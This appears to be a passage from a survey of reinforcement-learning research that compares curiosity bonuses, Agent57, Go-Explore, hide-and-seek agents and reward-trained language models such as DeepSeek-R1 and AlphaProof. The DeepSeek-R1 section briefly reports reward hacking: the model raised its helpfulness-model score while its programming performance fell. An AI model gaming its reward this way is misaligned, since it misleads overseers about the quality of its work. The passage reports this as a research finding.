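The RND bonus more than tripled the agent's score in Montezuma's Revenge and let it succeed in Venture, where it failed without it. RND changed scores little in Gravitar and Solaris, and no version of the agent found any positive reward in Pitfall!.

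The agent with the next-screen bonus did worse at Montezuma's Revenge than the agent without any bonus. Burda and colleagues found it moving back and forth between two rooms. The test conditions included "sticky actions", which randomly repeat the agent's previous action, so an agent at a doorway could not predict which room it would be in next. That unpredictability kept earning it the bonus, as a television showing random images would. Whether curiosity helps therefore depends a good deal on how designers define it.

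In another experiment, Burda and colleagues trained an agent only on the RND bonus, without the game's own reward. It still found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and its game score rose for a while because it learned to collect the keys it needed to reach new rooms. Without task reward, it had no reason to keep collecting points once doing so became familiar, so its scores were not consistently high.

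### The same bonuses across sixty games

Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, asked whether such gains hold up when everything else is equal. They gave one learner, Rainbow, several different bonuses and tested each on 60 Atari games for 200 million frames. The baseline explored by the $\epsilon$-greedy rule, which sometimes picks a random action. These were the results on the seven games that researchers had classed as hardest to explore:

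| Game | $\epsilon$-greedy | RND | Pseudo-counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 |
| Pitfall! | −5 | −2 | −7 |

Both bonuses greatly raised scores in Montezuma's Revenge, and RND was hardly better than the older pseudo-counts. In the other six games, neither bonus clearly beat random actions. Across the full set, the bonuses raised scores in a few games and lowered them by a similar amount in others. For example, RND cut the score in Chopper Command from 12,578 to 2,675, and pseudo-counts raised the score in Seaquest from 16,045 to 27,028.

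Ali Taïga and colleagues first set the weight of each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, as was common practice, which could have affected their results. Their overall findings stayed the same when they retuned RND and one kind of pseudo-count on five other games. When they extended training to a billion frames, most scores on the hard games levelled off or fell, and only RND in Montezuma's Revenge clearly benefited.

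Their RND agent was incomplete, though. In an earlier workshop paper, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that they used only the bonus formula and left out other techniques critical to RND's final score. One of these techniques let the bonus return continue past "game over", so that dying did not cut off the value of future discoveries. The negative result is good evidence against the bonus as a drop-in addition to any learner, but weaker evidence against a system designed around it.

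The two studies also show that results depend heavily on the learning algorithm. Without a bonus, PPO scored 0 in Venture and 105 in Private Eye, while Rainbow scored 1,592 and 26,039 on about a tenth of the frames. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest this is because Rainbow stores its past experience and replays important moments more often, so it can learn repeatedly from one lucky reward, which PPO cannot do without such a store. A reward that is too rare for one algorithm to learn from can be frequent enough for another, and a gain from adding curiosity to a weak learner may disappear with a stronger one.

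Only Noisy Networks, which adds random noise to the network's weights and leaves the reward unchanged, did better than $\epsilon$-greedy across the whole set. It scored only 2,435 in Montezuma's Revenge, but it more than doubled the baseline's score in Asterix.

### Agent57: choosing how much curiosity to use

If a bonus helps in some games and harms in others, one remedy is to let the agent adjust it. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Agent57* (2020). Their agent was the first to beat the average human score in all 57 games of the standard Atari set.

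Agent57 learns 32 policies at once. Each has its own weight $\beta_j$ for the bonus and its own discount factor $\gamma_j$, so they range from very exploratory to aimed only at game score. The bonus combines novelty within the current episode, which fades quickly, with RND's measure of novelty over all of training. Before each episode, a simple controller picks one of the 32 policies, favouring those that have recently earned the highest game scores, so task reward determines how much the agent explores.

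Agent57 also estimates the value of the task reward and of the bonus with separate networks. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues use a toy world to show why. It is a room of 15 by 15 squares, empty except for a coin. Touching the coin earns 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 200 steps. Even a bonus of 0.01 for each new square could add up to nearly 2, so an agent maximising the total reward would avoid the coin. An earlier agent, Never Give Up, used one network for all its policies, and as the bonus grew, even the policy meant to maximise only the task reward struggled to fetch the coin. That policy did much better with separate networks.

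| Agent | Novelty bonus | Controller | Games above average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | Yes | Yes | 57 |
| R2D2 with controller | No | Yes | 54 |
| R2D2 | No | No | 52 |
| MuZero | No | No | 51 |
| Never Give Up | Yes | No | 51 |

The most important result for the dispute about curiosity is that R2D2 with a controller beat the human score in 54 games without a bonus. The controller adjusted only how far ahead the agent looked. This agent beat the human score in three fewer games than Agent57 but had a higher average score over the whole set. Never Give Up, which had the bonus but could not adjust it, beat the human score in fewer games than plain R2D2. So curiosity probably added the last few games to Agent57's total, and only because Agent57 could turn the bonus down in other games.

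Not all of those last games were difficult because of exploration. Agent57 took longest on Skiing, mastering it after 78 billion frames, or roughly 41 years of continuous play. The penalty for missed gates comes only at the end of the game, so the difficulty is connecting an early mistake with a late result. R2D2 also beat the human score in Skiing, without a bonus, when Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues set its discount factor to 0.9999.

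### Go-Explore: returning before exploring

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue that novelty bonuses have two weaknesses. An agent may use up the bonus near the start of a promising route, wander off and never come back. It may also die before it gets back to the edge of known territory, because it takes random actions along the way.

Their system, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the places it has reached and how it got there. It repeats four steps:

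1. Pick a place from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Go back there, usually by restoring a saved state of the simulator.
3. Explore from that point with random actions.
4. Add any new places to the archive, and replace an old route if the new one is shorter or scores more.

Go-Explore shrinks each screen to a coarse image and treats screens with the same coarse image as the same place. This first phase trains no network. A network then learns from the best routes as if they were human demonstrations, with sticky actions added so that it can't succeed just by memorising button presses.

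The resulting agents averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge, about four times the previous best under the same rules. In Pitfall!, where earlier methods had scored nothing under those rules, they averaged 6,954, slightly above the human average. When Ecoffet and colleagues defined places by room, position, level and keys held, the average in Montezuma's Revenge rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million. Roitblat's complaint about built-in knowledge applies to this fortyfold gain, because the designers specified which features of the game matter.

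Restoring saved states is another advantage that a real robot would not have. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore also trained a version that had to return to earlier states by playing. Given the same knowledge of rooms and keys, this version averaged 97,728 points, so the method does not depend entirely on restoring states.

"First return, then explore" also compared Go-Explore with a novelty bonus on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and received no reward for anything else. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. Adding a count-based bonus, which used Go-Explore's definition of places, did not help. The arm earned extra bonus for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. Go-Explore found successful routes to all four shelves with a fiftieth of the frames.

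Go-Explore is strong evidence that hard tasks need directed exploration, but evidence against the stronger claim that the agent must be rewarded for curiosity. Like AlphaZero's search, it uses novelty to choose what to try next but never adds it to the return.

Agent57 and Go-Explore largely settled whether an agent can beat an average human on the Atari benchmark. That standard is lenient: in Montezuma's Revenge, the average human score is 4,753 and the human record is 1.2 million. Later work has concentrated on meeting the standard with less experience. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), the agent MEME scored about 862,000 in Asterix after 200 million frames, while Agent57 scored about 763,000 after 90 billion. A new high score on these games would now be little evidence of whether reward is enough.

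### Hide-and-seek: competition instead of curiosity

Atari games have one fixed task and no opponent that improves. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether competition could replace an intrinsic bonus. They trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with walls, boxes and ramps. Hiders received +1 at each step when all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and seekers received the opposite. The agents could move objects and lock them in place, but received no reward for doing so.

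Self-play again acted as a curriculum. The hiders first learned to run away. After about 25 million episodes they were building shelters out of boxes, and 75 million episodes later the seekers were using ramps to climb in. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area before the seekers could move. By 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter, exploiting a quirk of the physics. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes first.

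For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained agents in the same kind of world on novelty alone. With a count-based bonus that considered only the positions of boxes, the agents moved around and pushed boxes a lot. As the bonus took in more detail, such as rotation and speed, they moved the boxes much less, presumably because an agent could then find novelty without touching anything. Random network distillation (RND) did slightly better than counts when both used the full description. The designers had to choose what counted as novel for the curious agents, whereas the competing agents learned what mattered by playing the game.

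The hide-and-seek experiment compared competition with curiosity but did not test the two together. Only the hide-and-seek agents had a task, so it is not surprising that their behaviour looked more purposeful than that of the curious agents. Movement is also only a rough measure of useful interaction.

The transfer tests were fairer. Baker and colleagues used five new tasks in the same simulator to compare networks trained on hide-and-seek, networks trained on a count-based bonus and networks with random weights.

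| Test | Result for hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Lock four boxes in an unknown order | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Count objects that have gone out of sight | Slightly worse than count-based training |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as random weights, but slower to learn |

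The last result is the most disappointing, because hiders build shelters all the time. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the game to be reused. Competition can therefore lead to complex behaviour without a novelty bonus, but here it produced little general competence.

### Novelty bonuses for language models

Rare reward is also a problem for language models trained with RLVR, because one early mistake can ruin a long chain of reasoning, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out. Training also tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives, so the model may stop making the unusual attempts it could learn something new from.

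Researchers have adapted most of the remedies used in games. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists bonuses for randomness in the model's choices, rare outcomes and novelty in meaning, and a version of RND. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) briefly describes CDE, a method that rewards answers to which the model assigns low probability or for which several value estimates differ.

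In the most direct comparison so far, task reward alone expanded what an agent could solve more than task reward with an intrinsic bonus. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained a language model to answer questions by retrieving paragraphs. One version received 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 otherwise. The other received the same reward, plus 0.1 if it had retrieved a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the training batch had retrieved. All other settings were the same.

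A memory conflict stopped the run with the bonus after eight of its ten passes through the data, so the size of the difference is unreliable. The proposed explanation is still plausible. Before any reward training, the base model already produced 40 to 45 different sequences of queries per problem, so it had little to gain from a bonus for trying more.

*How You Begin is How You Reason* (Xu, Chen and Chen, 2026) reports a more favourable result, comparing standard RLVR with a method called IMAX on models of three sizes. IMAX trains a set of soft prefixes, which are learned inputs that steer the model towards different ways of reasoning, and adds a reward for diverse, task-relevant reasoning. It improved pass@4 by up to 11.60% and average accuracy over four attempts by up to 10.57%. The baseline lacked the prefixes as well as the extra reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reward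 contributed.

Bonuses can also make RLVR unstable, even when their weight is small. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a question, all wrong, and one of them earns a novelty bonus of 0.1. GRPO, a common training algorithm that the next section explains, usually rescales rewards within each group of answers. After rescaling, the unusual wrong answer is 2.65 standard deviations above the group's average, the same as a single correct answer with a reward of 1 would be. On the hardest questions, where the model most needs to explore, the bonus could therefore teach it to give unusual wrong answers.

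*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) deals with this by training two models. An explorer receives the novelty bonus and may deteriorate as a result. A filter removes its failed attempts, and a separate student learns from the rest, then trains with ordinary RLVR on correctness alone. The student can benefit from the explorer's discoveries without receiving a reward for novelty. Go-Explore divides the work similarly, with a search that finds good routes and a network that learns from them.

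Other designs keep the bonus in the main reward but change what it measures. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which covers tasks that a program cannot check, averages the model's internal activations over each answer and gives a larger bonus to answers whose averages differ from the rest of the group. *CURIO* (2026) applies a curiosity bonus while a model trains on the same problem it is trying to solve. It trains a second model to predict how the first one's internal state will change, and gives a bonus for prediction errors at tokens that were not among the first model's top choices. Both methods conveniently measure novelty inside the network, but that novelty does not necessarily reflect a new idea.

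### Confidence in place of correctness

Intuitor, from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), goes further and removes the correctness reward altogether. The model writes several answers to a question, and training reinforces those in which it was most certain of its words. Intuitor measures certainty by how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from uniform. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_V$, the score at each position is

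$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p)=-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V p_j\big),$$

and the answer's reward is the average over its tokens. With only two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0, while 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 score 1.61.

Intuitor's reward is intrinsic because it comes from the model itself, but it is close to the opposite of curiosity. It rewards the model for being confident, whereas RND rewards an agent for going where its predictions fail.

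Intuitor's reward does not depend on whether the answer is right. A model that assigns 99% probability to a wrong token gets the same score as one that assigns 99% to the right token. The method can therefore improve accuracy only if earlier training has left the model generally more confident when it is correct. In a network with random weights, confidence would be unrelated to correctness, and the reward would reinforce arbitrary behavior. Even a good base model could raise its reward by becoming more confident about everything. So success with Intuitor would show that pretraining had left useful knowledge in the model, but it would be poor evidence that an intrinsic reward can replace task reward.

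### When a bonus helps

A novelty bonus is most useful when reward is too rare for the learner to find and retain by chance. How rare that is depends on the algorithm, as Venture shows. A bonus also matters more when the agent has one fixed task. Hide-and-seek players had opponents who kept changing the problem, and AdA learned to experiment because doing so earned reward across many tasks. Finally, it matters more when the agent has no prior knowledge. The language model that retrieved paragraphs already knew dozens of sensible things to try, while an Atari agent starts by pressing buttons at random. (Minecraft agents, which the section on pretraining covers, allow a closer look at this last condition.)

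None of these experiments varied all three conditions together, so it is hard to tell which matters most. But the conditions explain why the evidence looks mixed. Montezuma's Revenge combines rare reward, a fixed task and no prior knowledge, and bonuses have their clearest record of success in this game. Researchers who generalised from it overestimated how often agents need bonuses.

Even there, the novelty bonus has limits. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key can open any door but works only once. To finish the level, the agent has to save two keys for the last two doors and pass up the immediate reward for opening easier ones. Burda and colleagues found that their agent rarely did so. The bonus was good at getting the agent to try unfamiliar objects and jumps, but it was far too small to make the agent give up immediate points to reach a room it had never seen.

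## Language models trained on answers that can be checked

A language model trained on trillions of words often solves a problem within a few attempts, unlike an Atari agent that presses buttons at random. Developers can therefore train it by rewarding correct answers, without adding a novelty bonus. DeepSeek-AI (2025) described the best-known example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in the *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* and its supplement.

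### How far the likeness to AlphaZero goes

Developers of language models usually fine-tune a base model on good answers, many written by people, and then train it on reward. AlphaGo was trained in the same order, starting with human games, but AlphaGo Zero skipped that first step. DeepSeek-AI also skipped it for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), the company rewarded correct answers instead of teaching the model to follow human-selected examples of reasoning. DeepSeek-AI argues that such examples can hold a model back because people often leave out the steps in which they reflect on and check their work.

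Unlike AlphaZero, which started from random weights, DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. That text included a substantial amount of mathematics and code, with many examples of step-by-step reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek-AI says it did not add these on purpose, but accepts that the base model may have learned from them. The model had therefore already been trained on human solutions before reinforcement learning began, although the reinforcement learning itself used none.

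DeepSeek-R1-Zero also trained without a tree search or an opponent. Self-play had kept AlphaZero's success rate near one half, and pretraining did much to put DeepSeek-R1-Zero's in a similar range. Near the start of reward training, the model already solved about 55% of the problems at the hardest of the five difficulty levels in MATH, a standard set of competition problems.

The training set had 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming questions, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. A mathematical answer earned 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and code had to pass a set of hidden tests. DeepSeek-AI left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check automatically. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that the model also earned reward for following a required format that separated its reasoning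 from its final answer.

### Two correct answers out of eight

DeepSeek-AI trained the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question $q$, the model writes a group of $G$ answers $o_1,\dots,o_G$, which receive rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

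Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each correct answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. Training makes the two correct answers more probable and the six wrong ones less probable. If seven were correct, each correct answer would have an advantage of only 0.38, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when the question is hard for the model.

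The weights $\theta$ change so as to increase

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right],\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}.$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the answer's probability under the new weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function limits how far one group of answers can move the model. If $\epsilon=0.2$, for example, a correct answer stops contributing to the update once it has become 20% more probable, and a wrong one once it has become 20% less probable.

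The last term penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, much as AlphaStar's training penalised it for departing from human play. But DeepSeek-AI periodically replaced the reference with the latest version of the model being trained, so the model could move far from the base model over thousands of steps.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0, and so are the mean, every numerator and the standard deviation. Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero, so every advantage is 0 and the group affects the model only through the penalty term. Eight correct answers have the same result, because every reward equals the mean. The model learns from reward only when a group contains both successes and failures, which happens with probability $1-p^8-(1-p)^8$ if each answer is correct with probability $p$.

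| Chance that one answer is correct | Groups of eight that teach something |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| $10^{-23}$ (random five-token answer) | $8\times10^{-23}$ |

Developers often remove the useless groups. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) leave out any question on which all answers score the same, and permanently drop questions that the model gets right at least 90% of the time. XLand's task filter similarly rejected games that were too easy or too hard. Filtering cannot make a question useful if the model never solves it.

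GRPO is convenient but probably not essential. PPO, the older algorithm also used for Montezuma's Revenge, normally trains a second network, often as large as the model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. That is difficult when the model may correct a mistake later in the answer. In a test by DeepSeek-AI on a smaller model, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO but came close after careful tuning.

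### Higher scores and more self-checking

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the hardest MATH problems rose from about 55% to 90% over about 10,000 training steps. Its accuracy rose from about 78% to 95% on the second-hardest level, and on the easier levels it soon reached 90–95% and stayed there.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, is harder. Nature Asia reports final scores of 77.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and 79.8% for its successor R1, whose score is from the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek-V3, a conventionally fine-tuned version of the same base model, scored 39.2%. The gap is too large to be noise, but it isn't an exact measure of the effect of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because the models also differed in their other training.

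Some of the test questions could have been in the pretraining data, which ran to July 2024, after that year's AIME. DeepSeek-AI removed about six million mathematical texts that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or its solution, but acknowledges that this filter would miss paraphrases. A better check is China's 2024 national high-school olympiad, held after the data ended. R1 scored 78.8% on it and DeepSeek-V3 scored 43.2%, so leaked answers probably don't explain most of the improvement.

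The model also learned to write longer chains of reasoning, although the reward did not depend on length. Longer answers gave it more chances to find a mistake. Using GRPO also helped. The usual form of PPO subtracts a small penalty from the reward at each token, which can discourage long answers, while GRPO puts the penalty in the training objective. Khatri and colleagues later found that raising the limit on a model's output from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to higher final scores.

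DeepSeek-AI measured self-checking by counting words that three experts had chosen, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

These counts suggest that the model checked its work more often, but longer answers would contain more of the listed words even without more checking. The list also includes "but" and "however", which people use for many other purposes, and a word like "wait" doesn't show that the model corrected anything. The accuracy figures are better evidence that its reasoning improved.

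If the model did learn to check its work more often, it resembles AdA, which learned to experiment because experiments led to reward. But AdA started from random weights, whereas DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on text with many examples of people correcting themselves. Reward may have made an existing behavior more common instead of producing a new one. Base models differ in how often they already show such behaviors (see the section on pretraining).

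### What the answer checker ignored

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output was hard to read. The model mixed languages within a single answer, probably because its pretraining data was mostly Chinese and English, and its closing summary gave only the final answer. These defects follow from the reward, because a chain of reasoning that switches between English and Chinese receives a reward of 1 if the final number is right, just as a clear explanation does.

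DeepSeek-AI therefore built R1 in four stages, starting again from the base model:

1. It fine-tuned the model on a small set of readable solutions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had written the originals, and human annotators and other language models rewrote them in a more natural style.
2. It trained the model on reasoning questions with rewards for correctness, format and keeping to one language.
3. It fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning samples selected from the model's own output, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
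4. It trained the model on reward again, this time also using reward models, which are networks trained to predict which answers people would rank as more helpful or less harmful.

In a comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, the language reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered programming scores. Answering in one language clearly benefits readers, but apparently was not necessary for getting the answers right.

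The last stage needed more care because it involved human preferences. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* points out that these are subjective, while mathematics and code have answers that can be checked. When DeepSeek-AI used its helpfulness model as the reward, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. The language model had learned to score higher without giving better answers, a failure known as reward hacking. Task reward from an answer checker is much harder to exploit this way, but it covers far fewer tasks.

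R1's conversational style is also weak evidence about what reward produces. R1 often reasons in the first person, which DeepSeek-AI attributes mainly to heuristics its engineers chose. Human preferences influenced R1's training at several points, so it is less informative as an experiment than DeepSeek-R1-Zero, though it is a more useful product.

### AlphaProof and the proof checker

A model can reach a correct final number through faulty reasoning. The program AlphaProof avoids this problem by writing proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can verify every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents AlphaProof as a descendant of AlphaZero, and it resembles AlphaZero more than DeepSeek-R1-Zero does. A network proposes steps and estimates how difficult the rest of the proof will be, and a tree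 search uses both to decide which steps to explore next.

AlphaProof also began reinforcement learning with a pretrained network. The 3-billion-parameter network first learned to predict the next token on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. It then learned to imitate human proofs from about 300,000 examples, each pairing a stage of a proof with the step a person took next. Hubert and colleagues describe the pretraining as an essential foundation for learning from the much smaller amount of formal mathematics.

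During reinforcement learning, the agent loses 1 point for every step, and the episode ends when Lean accepts the whole proof or the time runs out. The shortest proof therefore earns the best return. If a step splits a goal into two parts that need three and five more steps, the return from that point is −5, the value of the longer part, not −8. This encourages the agent to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

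A prover needs many different problems to train on, whereas Go always starts from the same empty board. People have written few problems in Lean, so Hubert and colleagues had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. A bad translation can still be useful for training, because the agent tries to disprove statements as well as prove them.

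For very hard problems, AlphaProof can continue to learn during the test. A language model generates many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and the agent trains on these. The variants can give it a path from problems it can solve to one it can't, which is exactly what a question with eight wrong answers lacks. Hubert and colleagues tested this on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry, and on problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. They measured computing in hours or days on one of Google's TPU chips:

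| Computing per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days of training on variants of the problem, far longer than contestants get. Human experts had translated the problems into Lean. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, another language model had suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

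AlphaProof is strong evidence that training on reward can improve a network well beyond what it learned by imitating human proofs. Its success rate on held-out problems rose throughout the main phase of reinforcement learning, which used about 80,000 TPU-days. But the network had already learned from text and human proofs before that phase, so the result doesn't show what reward could have achieved without them.

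### Scaling up the reward training

If reward can produce general competence, one would expect more reward training to keep helping. Khatri and colleagues studied this in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total (a GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics chip of the kind used to train AI). They tested models on 1,000 mathematical problems held out from the training collection and fitted the average share of correct answers, $R_C$, with an S-shaped curve:

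$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the computing used for reinforcement learning, $R_0$ is the starting score and $A$ is the ceiling that the score approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing needed for half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, $C_{\text{mid}}=4{,}000$ GPU-hours and $B=2$. It scores 40% after 4,000 GPU-hours and 52% after 8,000. Doubling the computing from 16,000 to 32,000 GPU-hours raises the score only from 57.6% to 59.4%.

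Khatri and colleagues combined the best methods they found into a recipe called ScaleRL. They fitted a curve to scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it accurately predicted the score at 100,000. Scores on AIME problems also rose steadily, although they had fitted the curve only to scores on problems like those in training.

The ceiling depended on the training method as well as the reward. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%, with the same model and questions. The extra precision made much less difference for the 8-billion-parameter model once the other parts of ScaleRL were in place. Still, as with AdA's distillation, a model that stops improving may be limited by its training method rather than by what it can learn from reward.

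The starting model seems to matter even more. With one-sixth of the reward training, the larger Llama-4 Scout outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model. This fits the view that reward training builds on what pretraining provides, but the two models differed in design as well as size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining.

A fitted ceiling is also partly an assumption, since an S-shaped curve always levels off somewhere. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that the plateau usually appears only late, beyond what most training runs can afford. It compares the S-curve with a simpler formula:

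$$R(C)=R_0+B_{\text{lin}}\log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

In this formula, $R_0$ is the score at a reference amount of computing $C_{\text{ref}}$, and each doubling of computing raises the score by the same amount. If a doubling adds 4 percentage points, a model at 40% would need fifteen doublings, or about 33,000 times as much computing, to reach 100%. The formula must eventually fail, because no score can exceed 100%.

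Both formulas fit the results almost perfectly. In mathematics they also reliably predicted scores at up to twice the computing used to fit them, but they were less accurate for programming and planning. The results therefore can't show whether a distant ceiling exists. Someone who thinks reward is enough can cite the steady gains, while an opponent can reply that each further gain takes far more computing and that every run started from a pretrained model.

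### How much computing goes to reward

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 198 hours on 512 GPUs, or about 101,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek-AI puts the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Turning the base model into R1 took another 46,000 GPU-hours, including preparing examples. None of these figures includes pretraining. Khatri and colleagues calculate that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much computing as pretraining, which implies that pretraining took about 2.7 million GPU-hours.

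Reward training's share of compute has probably risen at other companies. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok-3 and Grok-4. These increases alone are not enough to calculate the share. If a developer started from DeepSeek's 3.75%, multiplied reward training by ten and kept pretraining the same, reward training would account for about 27% of the combined compute.

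However, the amount of computing used in each stage is a poor measure of how much a model learned from it. A pass/fail reward carries at most 1 bit of information. In a smaller experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-AI trained on 512 answers per step. If the full run also used 512 answers per step and lasted 10,000 steps, its correctness rewards carried at most about 5 million bits, less than a megabyte. Pretraining had used nearly three million tokens for each of those answers.

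The reward carries little information, so the model is unlikely to have learned most of its mathematics from it. The reward can still have a large effect if it selects among abilities the model already has.

### Judged by the four conditions

| Run | Random weights | Task reward only | Curriculum or other help | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | No, 14.8 trillion tokens first | Nearly, with added reward for format | Selected questions | Yes, new problems |
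| DeepSeek-R1 | No, also fine-tuned on examples | No, added rewards for language and human preferences | Four designed stages | Yes, new problems |
| AlphaProof | No, text and human proofs first | Yes | Tree search, translated problems, variants | Yes, competition problems |
| ScaleRL | No, pretrained models | Yes, correct answers | Removes questions that have become easy | Yes, mostly similar problems |

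None of these runs used an intrinsic bonus. They are good evidence that a strong pretrained model can get much better at mathematics without one. But they all fail the first condition, so we cannot tell from their success alone how much of the resulting competence came from reward.

DeepSeek's result is compatible with the conjecture in "Reward is enough", but it doesn't test whether an agent could acquire the knowledge that the model gained in pretraining by pursuing reward. DeepSeek's engineers chose the text and the prediction objective before the model had received any reward. A defender of the conjecture could reply that pretraining is only a fast way to gain experience, much like the library that Silver and colleagues allow, but their agent would learn from its books in order to earn reward.

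Repeating the run from random weights, the obvious control, would almost certainly fail. This would confirm that the method needs a competent starting model, but it would reveal little about how much reward can improve such a model. Researchers have to measure that by comparing the same model before and after reward training, including with several attempts per problem (pass@k) and with rewards assigned at random.

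## Comparing a language model before and after reward training

Reward training can raise a language model's score in two ways. The model may learn to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may become more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. If reward training only improves reliability, then the model learned the abilities in pretraining, and reward training selected among them.

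Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities by giving the model one attempt per problem, because a model that solves a problem one time in fifty will usually fail and look as if it can't solve it at all. They therefore give the model many attempts at each problem, before and after training, and count the problem as solved if any attempt is correct.

### Success in k attempts

The comparison uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model answers a problem correctly with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$.

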